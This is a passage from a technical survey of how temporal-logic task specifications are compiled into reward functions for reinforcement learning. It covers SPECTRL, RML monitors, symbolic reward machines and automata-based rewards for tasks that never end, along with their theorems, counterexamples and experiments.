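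Showing the agent only the top of the stack made a large difference in training. Varricchione and colleagues used mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. The agent that saw only the top symbol learned to complete the task in all three, while the one that saw the entire stack did so only in the smallest. A counting automaton trained with ordinary Q-learning also managed only the smallest maze, and one trained with the additional updates managed none. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the counting automata, which had to store the route as a number in base 4. The number of additions this took grew exponentially with the length of the route, and episodes were limited in computing time as well as steps. In the letter task, the counting automaton with additional updates did about as well as the agent that saw the top of the stack.

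In another task, set in a continuous space, the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then reproduce, in reverse order, whether each number was odd or even. On the larger of two maps, the agent with the stack consistently completed the test episodes from the 20th training episode on. Two agents without a machine never did, although one had a recurrent neural network that could in principle have learned to remember the sequence.

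### Values taken from events

The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) was designed to check the behaviour of running software. In Donnelly and colleagues' system, the memory is the part of the specification still to be satisfied. The monitor rewrites it after each event, much as the compiler rewrote the "until" formula. But an RML specification can also store a value from an event and use it later. For example, it can require a robot that has moved north by some distance y to move south by the same distance next, without listing the possible values of y.

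In the main experiment, the letter A displayed a number N from 1 to 10, and the agent then had to visit B, C and finally D, N times. The RML agent learned the task for all ten values, with 20 runs for each. The counting automata used for comparison failed whenever N was above 3, but only because Donnelly and colleagues had written no transitions for larger numbers. The result therefore shows how much work it takes to write the specification, not how well the agents learn. For values up to 3, the RML agent learned faster than a counting automaton with ordinary Q-learning and more slowly than one with the additional updates, but the systems used different rewards, which makes their learning speeds hard to compare.

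Donnelly and colleagues also consider a task in which the agent must go to C if it has seen A fewer than M times, and to D otherwise. A counting automaton can handle this task with one counter. It sets the counter to M at the start, subtracts one each time the agent sees A until the counter reaches zero, and checks whether the counter is zero when the agent reaches B. They argue that the automaton needs a number of branches that grows with M, because it can compare a counter only with zero, but counting down from M makes those branches unnecessary. RML still has the advantage that the author can write the comparison directly.

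This flexibility means that a specification can have infinitely many monitor states, and tabular Q-learning is then not guaranteed to converge. All the experiments used tasks with finitely many monitor states. Donnelly and colleagues leave open exactly what RML monitors can express and which questions about them an algorithm can decide.

### Conditions on raw observations

Symbolic reward machines, which Krug and Neider (2026) introduce in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, have finitely many states and add no memory, but they read observations directly. Their transitions have conditions such as "x is at least 5 and less than 6", whereas an ordinary reward machine needs a labelling function to indicate that the robot is in a particular office.

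One of their tasks takes place in an office of 15 × 11 cells. The robot visits one inner office, then another, then returns to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. With the symbolic machine, the agent learned the best policy, as it did with an ordinary reward machine and a labelling function. Q-learning without a machine did poorly. In a continuous version of the office, a neural network that received the last 100 observations also did poorly, although Krug and Neider judged that 100 should cover the task. Agents with a symbolic machine did well there but did not reach the best possible score. The proof of convergence does not extend to neural networks.

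A second algorithm infers the machine from observed rewards. Whenever the current machine predicts the wrong reward, the algorithm finds the smallest machine that agrees with all the mismatched runs so far, given a chosen number of conditions per state. In the continuous office, it placed the boundaries of the first target area within about 0.002 of their true positions. It needed a template for the conditions, which here was a range for each coordinate. Such ranges suit positions and speeds but would work poorly for recognising an office in a camera image.

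When a person writes the machine, these conditions replace the labelling function, but someone still has to describe where each office is. The conditions also tie the specification to one map, so if the offices move, someone has to rewrite the conditions on x and y, while a formula about q and p can stay the same.

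## What does a complete compiler look like, from specification to trained policy?

The reward machine and Q-learning table for the corridor rely on having few states, and they give a reward only when the task is complete. A robot that moves through continuous space has infinitely many states, and on a long task it may never earn that reward by chance. SPECTRL, a compiler that Jothimurugan and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019, handles both problems. It takes a specification such as the running example, generates the memory and partial credit itself, and outputs a trained neural-network controller.

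### The language

The propositions in a SPECTRL specification are called predicates. They include the "reach x" introduced earlier and "avoid O", which holds when the robot is outside O. Users can write other predicates as code and join predicates with "and" and "or". Four constructs turn predicates into tasks. Each has a Boolean reading, which determines whether a run satisfies the specification, and a quantitative reading, which measures to what degree.

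| Construct | A run satisfies it when | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| achieve b | b holds at some step | the highest value of b at any step |
| φ ensuring b | the run satisfies φ, and b holds at every step | the degree of φ or the lowest value of b at any step, whichever is smaller |
| φ₁ ; φ₂ | some cut splits the run into a part that satisfies φ₁ and a later part that satisfies φ₂ | the smaller of the two parts' degrees, at the cut that makes this number largest |
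| φ₁ or φ₂ | the run satisfies φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of the two degrees |

The running example becomes

achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring avoid O

This differs slightly from the LTL formula. Runs have a fixed length, called the horizon, and "ensuring" applies to all of it. A robot that reaches p early must therefore stay out of O until the run ends, whereas the LTL formula requires nothing more after the visit to p.

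For the quantitative reading, the user supplies a number for each basic predicate, which must be positive exactly when the predicate holds. For "reach x", Jothimurugan and colleagues use 1 minus the distance to x, measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. For "avoid O", they use the distance to O, which is 0 everywhere inside it. Suppose a run passes within 0.3 of q, later passes within 0.4 of p, and never comes closer than 0.5 to O. The three values are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the run satisfies the specification to the smallest of these, 0.5. If the run had come no closer than 1.5 to p, the degree would have been −0.5.

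*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, 2023), a doctoral thesis with a corrected account of SPECTRL, describes the language as based on a fragment of LTLf. SPECTRL has no general "until" and no construct for doing two tasks in either order. To have the robot visit three places in any order, the user must write out all six sequences and join them with "or". In return, every task has a built-in notion of progress, which the compiler uses to give partial credit.

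### The task monitor

An earlier system called TLTL uses the degree of a run directly as its reward. But the degree depends on the best cut of a finished run, and a robot also needs guidance during the run about where to go next. SPECTRL therefore compiles the specification into a task monitor, an automaton with registers that store real numbers. Each transition has a condition on the robot's state and the registers, and a rule for updating the registers.

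For the running example the monitor has three registers. Register x₁ stores the value of "reach q" at the moment the monitor counts q as reached, and x₂ does the same for p. Register x₃ stores the smallest distance to O so far. There are four monitor states, written here as m₁ to m₄ because q already names a place:

| From | To | Condition | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁, heading for q | m₂, q reached | the robot is within 1 of q | x₁ ← 1 − distance to q |
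| m₂, q reached | m₃, heading for p | x₁ and x₃ are both positive | none |
| m₂, q reached | m₄, done | x₁ and x₃ are both positive, and the robot is within 1 of p | x₂ ← 1 − distance to p |
| m₃, heading for p | m₄, done | the robot is within 1 of p | x₂ ← 1 − distance to p |

Each state also has an always-available transition back to itself. Every transition lowers x₃ if the robot is closer to O than before. The reward in m₄ is the smallest of the three registers. The original task, with its fuel limit, adds a fourth register for the lowest fuel level so far.

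Unlike the reward machine for the same task, this monitor has no "failed" state. If the robot enters O on the way to q, x₃ drops to 0 and stays there, so the monitor can never leave m₂. If the robot enters O on the way from q to p, the monitor can still reach m₄, but the reward there is 0.

The compiler builds the monitor from the parts of the specification. "Achieve b" gives two states and a register for the value of b. "Ensuring b" adds a register that keeps the lowest value of b. For a sequence, the compiler adds transitions from the final states of the first monitor to the second monitor, which a run can take only if the first task earned a positive reward. For "or", it merges the two initial states. Apart from self-loops, the graph has no cycles, so a run can never return to a state it has left.

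### Letting the policy choose the transitions

When the robot is 0.9 away from q, the monitor can move to m₂ or stay in m₁. If it moves immediately, it stores 0.1 in x₁, and the run can then earn at most 0.1 because the final reward is the smallest register value. If it stays in m₁ until the robot is exactly at q, it stores 1, but the robot has spent time getting there. The earlier construction would remove this choice by tracking every possible state simultaneously, but here that would require a separate set of register values for every moment at which q might count as reached.

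SPECTRL leaves the choice to the policy. An action in the augmented MDP, SPECTRL's version of the product, is a pair (a, δ), where a is an ordinary action such as a velocity and δ is one of the monitor's transitions whose condition currently holds. A state is a triple (s, m, v) of environment state, monitor state and register values. If δ leads from m to m′ and changes the registers from v to v′, then

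P̃((s, m, v), (a, δ), (s′, m′, v′)) = P(s, a, s′)

so all the randomness still comes from the environment.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the specification exactly when some sequence of monitor transitions gives it a positive reward, but the policy still has to find that sequence. A robot that flew to q and then to p without choosing the transition to m₂ would get no credit for the task. According to the thesis, the monitor also needs one more step than the run, because each condition tests the state the robot is about to leave.

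The policy consists of a separate small neural network for each monitor state. Each network takes the robot's state and the registers as input and outputs an action, along with a score for each transition out of its monitor state. The policy takes the available transition with the highest score. The robot can thus learn different ways of moving toward q and toward p without a single network having to represent both.

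After training, the compiler combines the networks with the monitor to produce what Jothimurugan and colleagues call the projected policy, which runs in the original environment. The policy's memory holds the current monitor state and register values. Because the registers store real numbers, the policy is not strictly finite-memory, although the specification needs only finite memory.

### The shaped reward

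Before shaping, a run that ends in a final monitor state earns the reward computed from the registers, and any other run earns −∞. Call this reward R. It gives the learner nothing to work with until a run completes the task. SPECTRL replaces it with a shaped reward Rₛ. For a run that ends in a final state, Rₛ = R. For a run that ends in a non-final state m,

Rₛ = max α(sⱼ, m, vⱼ) + 2C_u (d_m − D) + C_l

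The symbols have the following meanings:

- α(s, m, v) measures how close the monitor is to leaving m. It is the largest quantitative value among the conditions for moving from m to a different monitor state. The maximum runs over the steps j from the monitor's arrival in m up to the step before the last.
- d_m is the number of transitions on the longest path from the initial monitor state to m, ignoring those that stay in place.
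- D is the largest such number for any monitor state.
- C_u is an upper bound on the absolute value of α in non-final states.
- C_l is a number lower than any reward a run can earn in a final state.

In the running example the longest path is m₁, m₂, m₃, m₄, so D = 3. Put q at (5, 10) and p, where the robot starts, at (5, 0). Suppose that C_u = 20 and C_l = −1. Six possible runs then earn the following:

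| What the robot does | Last monitor state | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| stays at the start, 10 away from q | m₁ | −9 − 120 − 1 = −130 |
| gets within 3 of q | m₁ | −2 − 120 − 1 = −123 |
| reaches q by going through O | m₂ | 0 − 80 − 1 = −81 |
| reaches q safely, then gets within 4 of p | m₃ | −3 − 40 − 1 = −44 |
| reaches q safely, then p by going through O | m₄ | 0 |
| completes the task, with a lowest register of 0.4 | m₄ | 0.4 |

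Because α lies between −20 and 20, rewards lie between −141 and −101 for runs that end in m₁, between −101 and −61 for m₂, and between −61 and −21 for m₃. The factor 2C_u makes each band as wide as the range of α, so the bands can touch but never overlap. A run therefore cannot receive a higher reward than one that gets further through the monitor, however close it comes to q. C_l keeps all these rewards below those of runs that reach m₄.

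Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that if R ranks one run above another, so does Rₛ. They also prove that when two runs end in different non-final states, the one with the larger d_m never receives a lower reward.

### Why the guarantee needs a deterministic environment

With a fixed starting state and no randomness, a deterministic policy always produces the same run, so its value is the reward for that run. A formula that preserves the ranking of runs therefore also preserves the ranking of policies. If the robot can complete the task, the best policy for Rₛ is also best for R, and it satisfies the specification because its reward is positive.

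In a random environment, a policy's value is its average reward over many runs, which depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their ranking. Suppose the robot has reached q and can take one of two routes to p. The direct route goes through O and always arrives, for a reward of 0. The safe route goes around O and completes the task in 95 per cent of runs, for a reward of 0.4. In the other 5 per cent, wind delays the robot and it runs out of time at a distance of 4 from p, for a reward of −44. The safe route's average reward is 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 44, or −1.82, so the best policy for the shaped reward goes through the obstacle. That policy's satisfaction probability is 0, compared with 0.95 for the safe route. The safe route has the higher average only if the robot runs out of time in fewer than about 0.9 per cent of runs.

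The unshaped reward R is worse still, for the same reason as the −∞ penalty for failure discussed earlier. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial with the same title as the thesis, that with a fixed horizon the compiler can avoid this problem by giving a reward of 1 at the end of a run that satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the probability of satisfying the specification, but the reward is as sparse as the one in the corridor. SPECTRL gives up the guarantee for random environments so that the learner has a reward it can follow from its first runs. Its developers claim only that the shaping also works well in random environments in practice.

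### Experiments with a simulated robot

The main experiments used a simulated robot on a plane. At each step the robot chose a velocity between −1 and 1 along each axis, and the simulator added random noise to its position. The robot used fuel in proportion to its speed and its distance from the vertical axis. Each run started at (5, 0) with 7 units of fuel and lasted 40 steps. The obstacle O was a square with corners at (4, 4) and (6, 6), directly between the start and the first goal in most tasks.

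| Task | Goals, in order, while avoiding O | Training runs that came close to 100 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | (5, 10) | 5 of 5 |
| φ₂ | (5, 10), without running out of fuel | 5 of 5 |
| φ₃ | (5, 10), (5, 0) | 5 of 5 |
| φ₄ | (5, 10) or (10, 0), then (10, 10) | 5 of 5 |
| φ₅ | (5, 10), (5, 0), (10, 0) | 5 of 5 |
| φ₆ | (5, 10), (5, 0), (10, 0), (10, 10) | 4 of 5 |
| φ₇ | (5, 10), (5, 0), (10, 0), (10, 10), (0, 0) | 4 of 5 |

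Task φ₃ is the running example. Without noise, the robot needs at least 37 of the 40 steps to complete the longest task, φ₇, even at full speed.

The learner was augmented random search, which makes small random changes to the networks' weights, compares the rewards of the resulting runs, and shifts the weights in the directions that did better. This method suits SPECTRL because it needs only one reward value for each run.

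Jothimurugan and colleagues compared SPECTRL with two other systems. TLTL used the same search algorithm as SPECTRL, but its reward was the quantitative reading of the formula. The constrained cross-entropy method (CCE) handles objectives and safety constraints separately. In both systems, a single network chose actions from the robot's state alone.

On φ₁, φ₃ and φ₄, TLTL did about as well as SPECTRL in at least some training runs, though it learned φ₁ and φ₄ more slowly. CCE did worse once the task included fuel as well as the obstacle. TLTL and CCE both did poorly on φ₅, φ₆ and φ₇, which Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute to the lack of memory. In φ₅ the robot has to go up from (5, 0) at the start but right when it returns there. In φ₃ it also returns to (5, 0), but the task ends there, so a robot without memory can go up one side of the obstacle and down the other. The longer tasks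 therefore show the value of the monitor, but they don't fairly compare SPECTRL's reward with TLTL's, because only SPECTRL's policy had information about which goals the robot had already reached.

Removing SPECTRL's shaping formula tests the reward better, because it keeps the monitor and changes only how unfinished runs are scored. Without shaping, SPECTRL learned nothing unless the search happened to try a policy that completed the task. Shaping mattered most on φ₅, φ₆ and φ₇.

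The published learning curves make training look more consistent than it was. Each task was run five times, but the plots drop the best and worst runs to exclude outliers and average the other three. On φ₆ and φ₇, this removes the one run that failed. The paper's introduction reports a success rate of at least 97 per cent on every task, which is hard to reconcile with those failures unless it describes only the successful runs.

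Jothimurugan and colleagues also measured how many sample runs SPECTRL needed on the five tasks with one to five goals in a row, and concluded that it scaled well. In *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) later tested it in a harder environment, with a robot in a building of 16 connected rooms, and found that it could not handle the longer specifications. They attributed this partly to SPECTRL training all stages of the task together, which their new algorithm, DIRL, avoids.

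In a review published on the NeurIPS (2019) website, a reviewer asked whether rewarding straight-line distance would leave the robot stuck behind physical barriers. The main experiments provide little evidence on this, because the robot can enter the obstacle region and can go around it in no extra steps by moving sideways and forwards at full speed at the same time. The formula also doesn't steer the robot around O on the way to q, since α in m₁ depends only on the distance to q. A robot that cuts through the obstacle gets the same credit as one that goes around it, until the monitor reaches m₂ and cannot continue.

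The last experiment used cart-pole, a standard simulation in which a cart has to balance a pole. Here the cart also had to move 0.5 units to the right and come back while keeping the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. Averaged over three training runs, SPECTRL learned the task faster than TLTL, and CCE did not learn it. Reviewers had objected that the submitted version had no cart-pole baselines, and the published version includes them.

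### What later systems kept

The language has lasted better than the original reward. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) still uses the same four constructs to write tasks, but turns each specification into a graph of subtasks and trains a policy for each subtask, as DIRL does. The shaping formula reappears in *DistSPECTRL* (2022), which extends SPECTRL to several agents. During training, a central program has access to the states of all the agents and the monitor, so it can calculate α for the whole group.

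*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) also combines an automaton with registers, but starts from LTLf formulas. Its labelling function gives each proposition a value between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. The monitor updates its registers after every step and outputs the current degree of satisfaction as a reward, so the learner doesn't have to wait until the end of a run for feedback. The product contains the monitor's state but not its registers, whereas SPECTRL's networks take both as input. The policy may therefore be unable to distinguish two histories with different register values, even though the next reward depends on those values.

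## How can a task that never ends be turned into a reward?

Suppose the robot in the running example has to patrol. It must visit q and p again and again and never enter O. In LTL:

(G F q) and (G F p) and (G not O)

A finite automaton has no step at which to reward a task that never ends. The compiler therefore needs an automaton that can accept or reject an infinite sequence, and a reward whose total reflects whether the automaton accepts.

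### Automata for infinite sequences

A Büchi automaton has the same parts as a finite automaton, but it accepts a sequence if it visits accepting states infinitely often. Four states are enough for the patrol:

| Current state | {} | {q} | {p} | {O} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting for q | waiting for q | waiting for p | waiting for q | failed |
| waiting for p | waiting for p | waiting for p | round complete | failed |
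| round complete | waiting for q | waiting for p | waiting for q | failed |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The only accepting state is "round complete". It replaces "done" from the finite task, but the automaton leaves it when it reads the next label. The automaton completes infinitely many rounds if the robot keeps visiting both places, however long each round takes, and only finitely many if the robot enters O or stops visiting one of the places.

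This automaton is deterministic, but some specifications have no deterministic Büchi automaton. One is "eventually always q", which requires the robot to reach q at some point and stay there forever. A deterministic Büchi automaton for this formula would have to accept the sequence that repeats the label {q} forever, so it would reach an accepting state after some number of steps. If the next label were {} and every later label were {q}, the sequence would still satisfy the formula, so the automaton would have to reach an accepting state again. Inserting a {} after each such visit gives a sequence with infinitely many accepting visits. The automaton would accept this sequence even though the robot leaves q infinitely often, which violates the formula.

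*An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) extends a 1969 theorem of Landweber's to a general condition on the set of states that a deterministic automaton visits infinitely often. A specification has a deterministic Büchi automaton only if enlarging such a set never turns acceptance into rejection. "Eventually always q" fails this condition, because a run that stays at q forever satisfies the specification, but a run that also keeps returning to other places does not.

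A deterministic Rabin automaton can express any LTL specification, but its acceptance rule is more complicated. The rule is a list of pairs (B, G), where B and G are sets of states. The automaton accepts if, for at least one pair, it visits B only finitely often and G infinitely often. For "eventually always q", the automaton needs only two states, "at q" and "away from q", and one pair, with "away from q" in B and "at q" in G.

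### Guesses as extra actions

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) keeps the simple Büchi rule but is not fully deterministic. It has an initial part, which contains no accepting states, and a deterministic accepting part. Once the automaton enters the accepting part, it never leaves. In the construction that most pipelines use, the initial part is deterministic too, so the only nondeterminism is in a few jumps to the accepting part, which the automaton can make without reading a label.

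For "eventually always q", the initial part is a single state, "undecided", with a jump to the accepting state "committed". The automaton stays in "committed" as long as it reads {q}, and any other label sends it to "failed". The jump is therefore a guess that the robot will never leave q again.

In the product MDP, each jump is an extra action that changes the automaton state but not the robot's position. The learner discovers when to jump by trial and error, just as it discovers where to move. If it jumps too soon and the robot leaves q, it cannot undo the jump, but it can choose differently in the next episode. SPECTRL's policy similarly chooses transitions of the task monitor.

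Every run the product accepts satisfies the formula. A run can also satisfy the formula without being accepted, for example when a robot stays at q forever but its policy never jumps. This does no harm as long as the best policy can avoid it. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses LDBAs for which some memoryless policy on the product always achieves the highest satisfaction probability. Büchi automata with unrestricted choices do not have this property, because the right choice can depend on what happens later in the run.

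The patrol needs no guesses, since its automaton is already deterministic and counts as an LDBA without jumps.

### Accepting end components

An end component of the product is a set of states and actions within which a policy can remain forever while visiting every state in the set. It is accepting if it contains an accepting state. In the corridor, walking back and forth between q in cell 0 and p in cell 4 forms an accepting end component, and each round trip takes eight steps.

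Under any policy, the states the robot visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. Once the robot is in an end component, it can stay there and visit all of the component's states infinitely often, for example by choosing at random among the component's actions. From an accepting end component, the robot can therefore satisfy the specification with probability 1, so the highest satisfaction probability is the highest probability of reaching such a component. A graph search can find these components when P is known, but a learner that doesn't know P needs a reward that leads it to them.

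Endless tasks are very demanding because an end component cannot include an action that might take the robot outside it. On the slippery floor, where the safe path completes a single trip with probability 0.95, a patrolling robot survives 100 trips with probability 0.006 and survives forever with probability 0. If every route carries this risk of sliding into O, no accepting end component exists and every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0. A robot that patrols for a year then scores the same as one that drives straight into O.

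### Rewards from Rabin pairs

The simplest reward, a fixed amount for each accepting visit, measures how often the visits happen rather than the probability of satisfying the specification. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that makes an accepting visit every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of making a visit at every step and a 0.5 probability of making none. The satisfaction probabilities are 1 and 0.5, but with a reward of 1 per visit the average rewards per step are 0.1 and 0.5, so maximising the average reward selects the wrong policy.

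Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, were the first to derive rewards from an automaton for infinite sequences. They used a deterministic Rabin automaton and gave each pair (Bᵢ, Gᵢ) its own reward function:

Rᵢ(s) = w_G if s is in Gᵢ, w_B if s is in Bᵢ, and 0 otherwise,

where w_G is positive and w_B is negative. The learner trains one policy for each pair, and a graph algorithm then checks whether any of them satisfies the specification with probability 1. Sadigh and colleagues stated a theorem that, if such a policy exists, this method finds one for some pair, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

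One of their experiments was a patrol like the one above, on a 5 × 5 grid. An action such as "upper right" moved the agent up or right with probability 0.4 each, and otherwise left it in place. The product had 150 states and the automaton had one pair, with rewards of 500 and −500. After 600 trials of 200 steps, the agent had learned to visit both places while avoiding the third, though the published evidence is a single path of 1,000 steps. In another, the learner adjusted the traffic lights at two intersections to keep queues short, on a product with 11,840 states. The resulting controller often met the specification in simulation.

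Hahn and colleagues disproved the theorem in 2018 with a counterexample on a square of four cells. A robot starts in one corner, the opposite corner is unsafe, and the other two are labelled g₀ and g₁. The robot can either rest or go, and going moves it to one of the two neighbouring cells, here with equal probability. It must eventually stay forever at g₀ or forever at g₁, without ever entering the unsafe cell.

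The robot achieves this with probability 1 by going once and then resting. But the Rabin automaton has a separate pair for each label, so only one label counts as success under each reward function. Under the reward for g₀, a robot that lands on g₁ maximizes its reward by going again, which takes it to the unsafe cell half the time. The best policy for either reward therefore satisfies the task with probability only 2/3.

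The method can fail even when there is only one pair. In the other counterexample, the pair's set B is empty, so there are no penalties. A safe action satisfies the specification with certainty, but a gamble earns a higher average reward whenever its chance of success is above one half.

### Why different numbers would not help

In the 2022 paper, Hahn and colleagues prove that no other choice of rewards can fix this approach. The proof covers translations that leave the product unchanged and base the reward only on the automaton's transitions and some parameters, such as a discount factor, even if those parameters depend on the environment.

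For example, a robot that is always at p or q, and chooses at each step where to be next, might be given the specification "eventually always q, or eventually always p". A Rabin automaton for this specification needs only two states, which record where the robot is. Always choosing q satisfies the specification from either place, as does always choosing p, so both policies must be best for the reward. With discounted or average rewards, any random mixture of the two is then also best, including a policy that flips a coin at every step. But that policy visits both places infinitely often, so its probability of satisfying the specification is 0.

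An LDBA avoids the contradiction because it has the memory that the Rabin automaton lacked, with one state for being committed to q and another for being committed to p. Once the policy has jumped to the state for q, going to p means failure. The theorem therefore rules out one way of using Rabin automata, but every LTL specification can still be turned into a reward. Hahn and colleagues list several translations that work, most of them from Büchi automata. One starts from a deterministic parity automaton, which assigns a number to each state and accepts or rejects a run based on the highest number that recurs forever. Converting a Rabin automaton into a parity automaton can increase its size by a factorial factor.

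### A fixed reward for accepting visits

In 2018, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, became the first to base the reward on an LDBA. Their version can have several sets of accepting states, all of which the run must visit infinitely often. The patrol could have one set for q and another for p. The program keeps a list of the sets still to be visited, called the accepting frontier, and the reward is

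R = r if the next automaton state is in a set on the list, and 0 otherwise,

where r is a positive constant. After a visit, the program takes that set off the list. When the robot has visited every set, the list starts again without the set it has just visited. A robot that steps in and out of q therefore earns nothing more until it has been to p, which removes the incentive to shuttle that the hand-written reward created.

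The list is a kind of memory, so the learner has to be able to see it. A later version, *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023), states that the current automaton state determines what is on the list. Whether this is true depends on the automaton. If it recorded only the latest label, a robot halfway between q and p would be in the same automaton state whichever place it had just visited, so the pipeline would have to add the list to the product state.

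The 2018 version has a theorem that the best policy for this reward has the highest satisfaction probability, with no condition on the discount factor. The argument is that the agent earns reward only by satisfying the specification, but a run that makes some accepting visits and then no more also earns reward. The 2023 version adds the condition that the discount factor is close enough to 1.

That condition is still not enough when the discount factor is constant. In the earlier comparison, one policy has a 0.5 probability of making accepting visits at every step, and the other is certain to make one every ten steps. Their expected discounted rewards are 50r and about 10r at γ = 0.99, and 500r and about 100r at γ = 0.999. The less reliable policy stays about five times as valuable however close γ gets to 1. The 2023 paper also suggests a discount factor that varies with the state, which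 solves the problem and which later work adopted under another name.

Hasanbeig and colleagues reported in 2018 that their method needed about a tenth as many iterations as existing approaches. The later version extends the method to continuous states, using a separate neural network for each automaton state, and applies it to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game notoriously hard for reinforcement learning. The guarantee does not cover neural networks.

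### A random exit to success

Hahn and colleagues' own solution, from 2018, removes the effect of frequency by adding a success state to the product. At each accepting visit, the run moves to the success state with probability 1 − λ, where λ is slightly below 1, and otherwise continues as normal. The learner maximises the probability of reaching the success state.

A run that would make b accepting visits in total reaches the success state with probability

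1 − λᵇ

If the visits continue forever, this probability is 1, whether they come at every step or every thousand steps. The policy that is certain to visit every ten steps now scores 1 and the less reliable one scores 0.5, as they should.

The remaining error comes from runs that make many accepting visits and then stop. Suppose policy A patrols on a battery that lasts exactly 100 rounds. Policy B first crosses a ledge to reach a charging station. In 40 per cent of runs the robot falls before it has completed a round, and in the rest it patrols forever. Policy A has a satisfaction probability of 0 and policy B of 0.6, but their scores depend on λ:

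| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99997 | 0.6 | A |
| 0.99 | 0.634 | 0.6 | A |
| 0.999 | 0.095 | 0.6 | B |
| 0.9999 | 0.010 | 0.6 | B |

The order changes when λ rises above about 0.9909. If the battery lasted 10,000 rounds, λ would have to rise above about 0.99991 for the order to change. Someone who needs only a few weeks of patrols might reasonably prefer A, but the formula requires a patrol that never ends.

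Hahn and colleagues prove that a policy's score is never below the true probability of acceptance and exceeds it by at most (1 − λ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting visits before the run settles into the part of the product where it stays. For policy A at λ = 0.999, this bound is 0.1, close to the actual error of 0.095. Every environment therefore has a threshold above which any λ yields an optimal policy. But the threshold depends on f and on the gap between the best policy and the next best, neither of which the learner knows in advance. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward machine can work for all environments, even when the task is only to reach a goal or avoid an obstacle. The limit-average construction in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* does work for all environments.

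When some policy can satisfy the specification with certainty, every λ between 0 and 1 is correct in theory, because only such policies score exactly 1. In practice, the difference between their score and that of a failing policy may be too small for a learner to detect. With λ = 0.5, a run that makes 20 accepting visits and then no more scores 0.999999.

Hahn and colleagues tested this with a model in which one action leads to a series of accepting visits and then a dead end, while the other leads to a stretch with no accepting visits and then endless ones. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of λ. At low λ, Q-learning's estimates for the two actions were equal, and the resulting policy chose between them at random. At higher λ, the policy chose correctly, although the estimate for the bad action reached the true value of 0 only at λ = 0.9999.

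They also ran the method on 21 small models, with up to 122 environment states and 25 automaton states. In each case, a model checker with full access to the environment confirmed the probability the learner found. In 19 of the models the best probability was 1, so the tests provide little evidence about tasks like the choice between A and B.

A value of λ close to 1 makes the reward very sparse. At λ = 0.999, the robot needs 1,000 accepting visits on average to reach the success state, which is about 8,000 steps in the corridor. An 80-step episode contains ten rounds and has only a 1 per cent chance of ending in success.

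### Two discount factors

Without discounting, Q-learning can settle on the wrong values. Suppose the robot can stand still forever, earning nothing, and the table's entry for doing so starts at 1. Each update replaces that entry with a weighted average of itself and the largest entry for the same state. If the largest entry is also 1, the update changes nothing, and standing still keeps the same value as certain success.

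Bozkurt and colleagues raise this problem and solve it with two discount factors. Their rewards and discounts depend on whether the current product state is accepting:

| Product state | Reward | Discount on everything later |
|---|---|---|
| accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| not accepting | 0 | γ |

If γ were 1, a run with b accepting visits would have a value of 1 − γ_Bᵇ, the same as its expected value in the scheme with the random exit. But the learner receives a small reward at every accepting visit instead of a large one at random, and no run has to end early. Setting γ slightly below 1 makes the value of standing still shrink to 0.

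The second discount factor brings back some dependence on frequency, so γ must be much closer to 1 than γ_B. Bozkurt and colleagues require (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) to approach 0 as γ approaches 1. A run that starts at an accepting state and returns to one every ten steps is worth

(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γ⁹)

With γ_B and γ both at 0.99, the run is worth only 0.105, less than one that makes accepting visits at every step with probability 0.5. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the first run is worth 0.991, more than the second.

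Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every policy approaches its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, and that once γ passes some threshold, the best policy for the reward is also best for the specification. As with λ, the threshold depends on the environment. Their experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, under which policy A would still rank above policy B. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that, for fixed discount factors, a bounded number of samples is enough to find a nearly best policy for this reward. No such bound exists for LTL in general.

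In both experiments, the robot trained for 100,000 episodes on a grid. It moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and sideways otherwise. In the simpler task, it had to avoid cells labelled c and reach a cell labelled a or b that it could never leave. The shortest route had a 20 per cent risk of entering a c cell. The robot learned a longer route with no such risk, and on arrival chose the jump that matched the label of its cell.

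In the other task, which never ends, the robot worked in a nursery. It had to go back and forth between its charger and a baby, avoid a danger zone, and fetch an adult if it woke the baby. The LDBA had 47 states and the product had 940. Bozkurt and colleagues show the learned policy for the four automaton states the robot visited most, and in those states the policy behaves as specified.

### Discounting only at accepting visits

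The state-dependent discount in Hasanbeig and colleagues' 2023 paper is simpler. The discount factor is a constant η below 1 at steps that earn a reward and 1 at all others, so time spent between accepting visits costs nothing. With a reward of r for each visit, a run with b visits is worth

r (1 + η + η² + … + ηᵇ⁻¹) = r (1 − ηᵇ) / (1 − η)

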